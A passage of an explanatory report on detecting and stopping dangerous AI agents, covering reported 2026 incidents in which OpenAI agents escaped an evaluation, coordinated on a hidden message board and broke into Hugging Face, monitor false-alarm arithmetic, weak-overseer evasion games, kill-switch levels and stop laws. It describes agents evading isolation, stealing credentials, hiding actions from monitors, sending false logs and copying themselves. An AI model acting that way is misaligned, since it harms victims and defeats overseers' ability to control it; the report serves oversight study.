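| OpenAI agents took over an internal software service | 26 June | 27 June (suspicious activity), 5 July (the takeover) | OpenAI's monitoring tools and response staff | 1 day, 9 days |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Between about 13 and 15 July | Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days |
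| The same break-in | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | April (earliest case) | 23–24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case |

The date for Hugging Face is a range because its post of 16 July says only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

OpenAI's nine days could easily have been longer. The alert that started its investigation, on 19 July, was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, and OpenAI had not stopped it, even though it was running the agents. Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and many of their runs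 had ended on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish.

The delays before July had a different cause, because people at OpenAI had seen some of the warning signs. In late May, a team observed agents using an improvised message board. On 27 June, on-call staff connected that day's alert to a message board too, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not recognize the significance of these communications. They treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, rebuilt that software and let the cybersecurity evaluations resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet the next day.

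The time to notice therefore runs until somebody who can order or advise a stop understands what the evidence means. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates the question of what evidence justifies intervening from the question of whose knowledge counts. The evidence need not be an attack in progress. A demonstrated way around the safeguards led the U.S. government to issue an order, after which Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. At OpenAI, evidence that agents were evading their isolation existed weeks before the break-in, but the people who had it did not treat it as a reason to stop.

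Anthropic's delay was much longer because it had not been looking for incidents. It began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier that its own agents had escaped. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts the same day and all three incidents by the next, among 141,006 runs. Searching new transcripts every week could have cut the delay from months to days, although that would still have been far too slow to contain a package that was online for an hour.

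Legislators have concentrated on a later step, how quickly developers report an incident after discovering it. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and began contacting the victims three days after identifying the incidents, and it published its account three days after that, so a seven-day deadline would have changed little in its case. Such a law might still help by prompting other companies to search their own records.

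OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. Staff then have half an hour to decide, so about an hour could pass before anyone starts to cut an agent off. In July, agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several clusters, and an hour's delay would have left plenty of time to prevent that. But on the morning of 11 July, only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal configuration, an agent posted live credentials where the other agents could use them, and a stop that took an hour would have come too late to prevent that.

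### When most alarms are false

A monitor that reacts to weaker signs will detect danger sooner, but it will also raise more false alarms. The fraction of its alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all sessions that are dangerous.

Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the rest. Among 10 million sessions, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions. Only 95 of roughly 10,095 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of dangerous sessions that the monitor catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

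*pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Most of the alarms are false even though the monitor is quite accurate, because harmless sessions far outnumber dangerous ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. Anthropic's review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate about 1 alarm in 26 would be real. Those runs tested hacking ability without the safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so ordinary sessions are probably much less dangerous. The catch rate of 95 per cent may be optimistic, since developers measure it in tests, which models sometimes recognise.

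A rule that stops the system at every alarm removes the time spent deciding, which is valuable when harm is fast, but it stops about 105 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. This may be a worthwhile trade-off if a stop affects only the session that caused the alarm. The operator interrupts about 1 session in 1,000, and a coding agent can resume from a recent snapshot once somebody has checked it. If every alarm shut down the whole model, the rule would be unworkable because the model would hardly run. A company with a million sessions a day would receive about 1,010 alarms a day, or one every minute and a half.

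Having people check each alarm before stopping anything also takes a lot of work. At half an hour per alarm, 1,010 alarms a day would take about 505 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of 63 people. Only about ten of the alarms would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt is a sensible protection against this, but it makes a hasty or overloaded reviewer more likely to order an unnecessary pause.

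A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it examines only the sessions flagged by the first, catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of the 95 real alarms in the first example, about 90 remain, along with about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. However, the pair misses about 10 dangerous sessions in 100 instead of 5, and the second check takes time. The calculation assumes that the monitors make mistakes independently, but two language models that read the same transcript may well be misled by the same excuse. It would therefore be better for the second monitor to use different evidence, such as records of network traffic.

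These figures treat dangerous sessions as isolated events, but in July they were not. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face after sharing ideas and tools on the message board. If OpenAI launched 50,000, the base rate was 1.4 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, about nine in ten of the example monitor's alarms would be real. The monitor would normally raise about 50 false alarms in 50,000 runs, and 700 attackers would add about 665 real ones. Operators should therefore track the number of alarms as well as judge each one, because a sudden jump can justify halting a whole evaluation even when no single alarm would. Counting alarms would not reveal one careful agent working alone.

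### When the overseer is weaker than the system

People cannot read all the logs, so AI models have to do much of the monitoring. When a developer monitors its most capable model, the monitor will often be a weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this gap in capability matters.

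They had language models play games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to evade oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to prevent it. From the results they gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill in each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

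Sides with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. A 400-point gap in general ability need not produce a 400-point gap in a particular game, because extra ability helps more in some games than in others.

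| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, so the weaker overseer adds almost nothing. The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time all succeed only about 73 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that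 gave the best result for each game, and success still fell further as the gap widened.

These numbers are weak evidence about real monitoring. They come from lines fitted to the games and extended to a chain of overseers that nobody ran. The researchers prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and the hidden backdoors were often obvious to people. In Wargames, a model only described its escape, and another model decided whether the plan had worked. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far less capable than the agents of 2026.

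Some of the details are more encouraging than the totals. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code because more of their altered programs worked, but their working programs were no more likely than those of weaker models to get past the Guard. A monitor of a long run also has many chances to notice something, whereas a Guard in these games gives one verdict or plays a few rounds. A weak monitor with a 10 per cent chance of recognising each dangerous act would catch at least one in 30 acts about 96 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent and the agent could not repeatedly exploit a blind spot. But a monitor that examines every act also has more chances to raise false alarms.

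Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the evader does. They also point out that ability stops mattering in simple enough tasks. For example, two superintelligent players of tic-tac-toe would always draw. This is a reason to give a weak monitor simple things to check, such as the payment limit, where extra ability does not help an agent unless it can find a way around the check. A weak monitor is much less suited to judging whether an agent's explanation is honest, because the agent can use its greater ability to make the explanation convincing.

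A monitor can recognise an unauthorised internet connection without understanding what the system is planning. OpenAI's agents made such a connection on 8 July, about three days before they broke into Hugging Face. To detect it, the monitor would have had to watch the shared software service as well as the sandboxes, because the agents used that service to get out.

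## Cutting off a system that is running

Once people decide to stop a dangerous system, how long that takes depends on where they intervene. An operator can end one agent's session with a single command, but if a utility disconnects a data centre from the grid, its computers can keep running for hours on backup power.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts stops by the level at which they act. At each level, the switch's owner is whoever has technical control of it. That may be someone other than the developer or owner of the AI system. Each level allows narrow and broad stops. On a network, for instance, someone can block a single internet address or cut the connections among many addresses.

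Whoever orders a stop has to find out where the incident comes from, which switch would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them. In July, Hugging Face could shut out the agents attacking it, but it could not ask OpenAI to stop running them because it did not know whose they were.

The table below applies this scheme to seven levels. The times are rough, and they start when somebody orders the stop.

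| Level | Who holds the control | Time to cut off | What else stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | User, operator or developer | Seconds | One task | Queued actions, delegated tasks, other sessions |
| Account and credentials | Security staff, developer or cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Legitimate work on the same account | Anything using credentials that nobody knows about |
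| Model service | Developer or hosting company | Minutes to hours | All other use of the model | Copies elsewhere, agents that switch to another model |
| Network | Data-centre operator, internet carriers | Minutes for one address, longer for every route | Other customers on the same connections | The computation itself, traffic on any overlooked route |
| Chip (proposed) | Whoever renews the chips' licences | Up to the length of one licence | Other work on the same chips | Chips without the mechanism |
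| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes if the operator is willing | Other customers in the building | Copies in other data centres |
| Power | Utility or grid operator | Hours or more if the site has backup | Everything else on the same supply | Computers on batteries and generators |

### Sessions and credentials

Ending a session does the least damage to other work, but it can leave some of what the agent started still running. Suppose an internet provider lets an agent change network settings and notify contractors, and somebody closes the session halfway through a task. As Tsipursky points out in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, a settings change may still be queued, and another process may be doing work the agent delegated. The agent's credentials may also still be valid.

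Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that give an agent access to other systems. Revoking them stops the agent from using those systems in any session. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* explains that a kill switch sits outside the model's reasoning loop, so the agent cannot ignore or disable it, but that it can also disrupt legitimate work. The software company MuleSoft has developed a kill switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the agent's credentials. Axios reports that MuleSoft claims the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can be true only of access that the product controls.

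Agents in tests have already acquired credentials and accounts unknown to their operators, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University. An operator can reduce this problem by issuing credentials that expire after an hour or so, even if nobody remembers to revoke them. This does not help with credentials that the agent has stolen from another organisation, which sets its own time limits.

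Many operators of AI agents seem to lack an adequate way to stop them. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis were classified as having no stop. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it, while for informational and economic harms the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. The collection includes only incidents that came to light, so these percentages may not hold for AI use in general.

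### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the U.S. government caused a stop in model service, although no agent had escaped. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

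At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Citing national security, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, within hours. Axios, in an article that Perez cites, reported at the time that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, though the shutdown may have taken a different amount of time.

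The government's reason was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

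Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities the government already knew about, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had comparable abilities. It also objected that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger.

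Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The government had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and more access returned on 30 June. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model worldwide on the same day if it keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But the shutdown was much broader than the order required, because Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign users. The shutdown also took a tool away from the cyber-defenders. The episode is weak evidence about stopping a dangerous agent, since Anthropic complied and neither model tried to stay in service.

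Withdrawing a model also leaves part of an agent in place. An agent combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model memory and instructions and connects it to tools. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another's. An agent that used Fable 5 could have kept running after 12 June by switching models, though perhaps less capably.

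### Networks and data centres

Cutting a network connection leaves the computers running but keeps the agent from acting on anything outside. A cooperative data-centre operator can disconnect the machines itself. If the operator doesn't help, the authorities have to approach the companies that carry the data centre's traffic. Colgan and colleagues list transit providers, internet exchanges and the colocation operator, a company that rents out space in a shared data centre. If the authorities miss even one route, the agent can still use it to act outside.

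The operator of a data centre can also shut down the servers. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", for example by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. He is right if the operator is willing and the agent is running only there. If the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems, the authorities may need a court order, which takes time. Even a willing operator may control only part of the system. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that the infrastructure behind AI systems extends over many data centres around the world.

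### Cutting the power

No software can run without electricity, so people often treat a power cut as the last resort. Colgan and colleagues conclude that U.S. authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which officials might want to cut off a running system. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates extra credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. They chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

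The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the computers that run the agent, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and about how the institutions involved would respond. The computers are hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those where a company could have trained it.

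Backup power makes a cutoff harder because data centres install it to keep running when the grid fails. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains that when the voltage drops, batteries or a spinning flywheel immediately take over and supply the computers until a generator starts. The equipment responds the same way whether the voltage loss is caused by a broken cable or a government order.

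Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Grid operators have documented several such transfers in the area served by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. On 10 July 2024, a faulty lightning arrester caused six short voltage drops in 82 seconds. Some data centres had controls that counted disturbances. These typically switched the data centre to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and about 1,260 of those stayed off for hours.

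A larger transfer followed on 22 July 2026, after part of a power line came loose. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts it at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest that the regional grid operator, PJM, had experienced. Data centres drawing almost 3,000 megawatts first switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused more data centres to switch about a minute later. They returned to the grid within half an hour.

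In these cases the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid and reconnected when their operators chose, so the records do not show how long they could have run without it. But the 2024 case shows that many can run for hours off the grid, and an agent could use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

For a power cut to work, someone must also disable the operator's on-site batteries and generators. An operator who agreed to that could have switched off the servers instead. Cutting grid power is therefore useful mainly against an unwilling operator, and even then it may have no effect until the generators run out of fuel. Colgan and colleagues call it at best a weak backstop and think a forced shutdown would more realistically go through the courts.

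Some operators are also building their own power stations. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. A site that generates all its own electricity has no grid supply to cut. The authorities might cut off its gas instead, but that would involve a different company and perhaps different laws.

A power cut can also affect people far from the data centre. When a large consumer suddenly disconnects, frequency and voltage rise across the grid, and a large enough rise can damage equipment. In July 2026, PJM needed nine minutes to bring such an imbalance back within its limits, though the grid suffered no significant harm. Grid operators could prepare for a cut if they knew about it in advance, but they could do less to protect the other services running in the same buildings. Dominion estimates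 that data centres in two clusters in northern Virginia process 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic.

### Chips that need a licence

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed building a different kind of switch into AI chips, which would run only with a valid operating licence. The licensing body would stop a system by not renewing the licence. It would not have to send the chips a command, so the system could not prevent the shutdown by blocking messages.

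Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes how this could work. A licence would cover a fixed amount of use, measured in time, arithmetic operations or tokens, after which the chip would need new permission. Designers could tie a chip to a known location or let it communicate only with chips on an approved list, which would limit how large a system people could assemble. Cryptography would restrict the hardware to permitted software, much as many phones accept only approved operating systems. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a 2024 report by university and industry researchers proposed storing the licence on an additional processor and considered chips that would disable themselves if somebody tampered with them.

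The length of the licence determines how quickly the switch stops the chips. Suppose each licence lasts an hour and the chips' renewal times are evenly spread. If renewals stop, half the chips halt within 30 minutes and the last one halts after an hour. Shorter licences would halt the chips sooner, but they would also make ordinary users more dependent on the renewal service. If chips renew only when their licences expire, a six-minute fault in the service would halt 10 per cent of the chips with hourly licences. With daily licences it would halt only about 0.4 per cent, but a deliberate stop could take a whole day.

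Opinions differ on how close such chips are. Keep the Future Human says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. According to Axios, CNAS agrees that versions of the technology exist but thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them. Both may be right, since a first version could stop an ordinary customer without stopping a state or a very capable AI. CNAS adds that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had the mechanism. Chips sold without it would remain outside the scheme unless somebody could add it later.

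*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sets out a broader plan that includes chip controls. Governments would define levels of AI capability that trigger a response, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, and limit the computing power used for training. They would then decide which data centres need oversight and install controls there, such as kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips. Governments would need to know where the large data centres are before an emergency, which would also help them find a dangerous agent.

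Hackers could attack the system for renewing chip licences, and a government could use it to shut down projects it disliked. Keep the Future Human also predicts that the scheme will cover increasing amounts of ordinary hardware as better chips fit the same computing power into smaller clusters. Better algorithms could also let people run dangerous systems on less computing power than the limits allow.

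### Copies that no switch reaches

The order against Fable 5 worked because its weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If somebody had found the same jailbreak in a published model, its developer could have removed the download page but not the copies people had already made. A stolen copy of unpublished weights would also be out of the developer's reach. Licensed chips could in principle stop a copy running on them, but smaller models can run on ordinary computers.

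An agent might also make the copies itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute found that models were improving at the skills needed to replicate themselves, but considered an attempt unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

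A simple model shows how thorough the people removing the copies would have to be. Suppose that every copy makes *b* new ones each day, and that people then find and remove a share *d* of all copies. The number of copies is multiplied each day by

(1 + *b*)(1 − *d*),

so it falls only if *d* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*). If each copy makes one new copy a day, people have to remove more than half of all copies every day. Starting with 100 copies, a removal rate of 60 per cent leaves about 21 after a week, while a rate of 40 per cent lets the number grow to about 358. In practice, each copy would need computing power that the agent had to buy or steal, which could slow the growth considerably. But people would probably find the least hidden copies first, so the removal rate might fall as well.

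Nguyen thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the system stops, because a harness can easily move and switch models. Even that might not be enough, because a copy with its own weights could keep running on a single computer and reconnect when the internet returned. The shutdown would also keep the people searching for the remaining copies from contacting one another.

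## Who may order a stop

A working switch is useless if nobody has the right to use it, or if the people who have that right don't know they should. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping a machine is a legal practice as well as a technical one. It requires a technical means of interrupting the system, the authority to use it, and a trigger, which is a rule about what evidence justifies a stop. It also requires a rule about whose knowledge counts, because the person who sees the danger may not be the person who can act on it.

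An escalator is easy to stop. It has a red button that anyone may press, and no one needs expertise to see that a person is trapped. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

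Stopping an oil refinery is harder, because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. The law therefore leaves the order to trained operators, who may be far from the first sign of trouble. After a refinery fire in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A similar rule at an AI company would give anyone who notices agents evading their isolation a formal way to recommend a shutdown to someone who can stop them.

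The developer of an AI agent, the company using it and the cloud provider each control some of the ways to stop it, and no law puts one of them in charge of the others. The agent may also accept orders from the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

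### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Perez's study of AI incidents examined what stopped harmful systems, when anything did. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his categories, and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop.

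Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the other 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means of stopping the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez classified what was missing as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make others use it. His example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. People documented its flaws and challenged it in court, but no institution had a procedure for suspending it. He classified what was missing as technical if somebody would first have had to build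 the means of stopping, as with a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky.

| Kind of harm | Law or authority missing | Technology missing | Share in which law was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

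For systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, the technology to shut them down was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that giving officials more authority over agents will achieve little until someone builds that technology. But 23 of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study contains very little evidence about the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face. Its data end in May 2026, before that attack.

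The figure of 80 per cent without a stop includes accidents that were over in seconds, because under Perez's rules withdrawing a system after its harm is complete does not count as a stop. The figure does not measure how often stops fail when somebody orders them. Stops that prevented all harm are also less likely to be reported, so stopping looks rarer than it is.

The division between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. In about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent did they agree on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, choosing mostly difficult ones, and changed five. He also decided beforehand to classify deepfakes and other fabricated media spread through platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledges that this choice heavily affects the result,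 and that another researcher might call the gap technical because nobody can reliably screen such material before it appears.

Neither the models nor Perez classified any incident as a harm that no stop could have prevented, even in principle. This seems too optimistic for a fabricated image that thousands of strangers have already copied. The finding for physical harms is more reliable because it does not depend on how he classified deepfakes, although it includes 18 chatbots and similar systems that caused harm through what they told people.

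Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, and neither is a clear case of a machine trying to avoid shutdown. In 2022 a driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### What the law requires now

Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards, and companies' own policies. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The forty include thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. If those were counted as one, the share would still be only seven of 28.

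Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it operates. The others apply to a service or the right to use it. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

Vietnam's law is the most complete of the three. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also order a suspension. In Korea, the head of any central agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown function to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build this function, so an agency head might order a company to activate one it does not have.

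The EU AI Act deals with stopping mainly in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, including some used in employment and education. Providers must enable a human overseer to interrupt these systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. Organisations using a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, even when used according to the provider's instructions. Public authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, but they cannot order anyone to press the stop button.

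The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A separate article lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers that do not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to what would be needed to stop a dangerous agent, because it applies to the model on which many agents run.

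The EU's rules rely heavily on what companies know about their own systems. Aviation regulators depend on manufacturers too, but airlines employ their own engineers, and independent investigators examine accidents. A hospital that uses a language model usually cannot inspect it. If the hospital notices a problem, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider and the authorities, but it cannot decide whether the model keeps running elsewhere.

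In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law lets the state halt the model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training, and every derivative under the developer's control, but not of copies that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to state beforehand when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

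The decision to stop a running model rests mostly with the company that operates it. Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model under some conditions, but not for stopping one already in use. In practice, companies have gone further than these documents. OpenAI, for example, has a rule of pausing when in doubt. But a company can change an internal procedure whenever it likes.

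### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lori Trahan, who had introduced another AI bill with Jay Obernolte, warned that the attack could be the first of a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass his bill that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The House had referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and in early October Perez still listed it among proposals that had not become law.

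The text before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

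The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
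- The system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would verify. A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating these emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A $20 million fine is about two weeks' revenue from the system for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, but about a seventh of one day's revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year. The fine may not be enough to make the larger company comply if it strongly objects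 to the order.

The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. All four kinds of incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Also, if the revenue rule applies to each model separately, a model released in June would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so its developer might be exempt during the months when people know least about how the model behaves. The same reading would exempt a model that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule, but it would be safer for Congress to settle both points in the bill.

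The bill also would not clearly have authorised the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. That order responded to a jailbreak, but the bill's emergency power begins only after an incident, so an official who wanted to act on a warning would still need another law.

### Attackers and officials

A shutdown mechanism for a widely used model would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to cause disruption. Attackers have gone after safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

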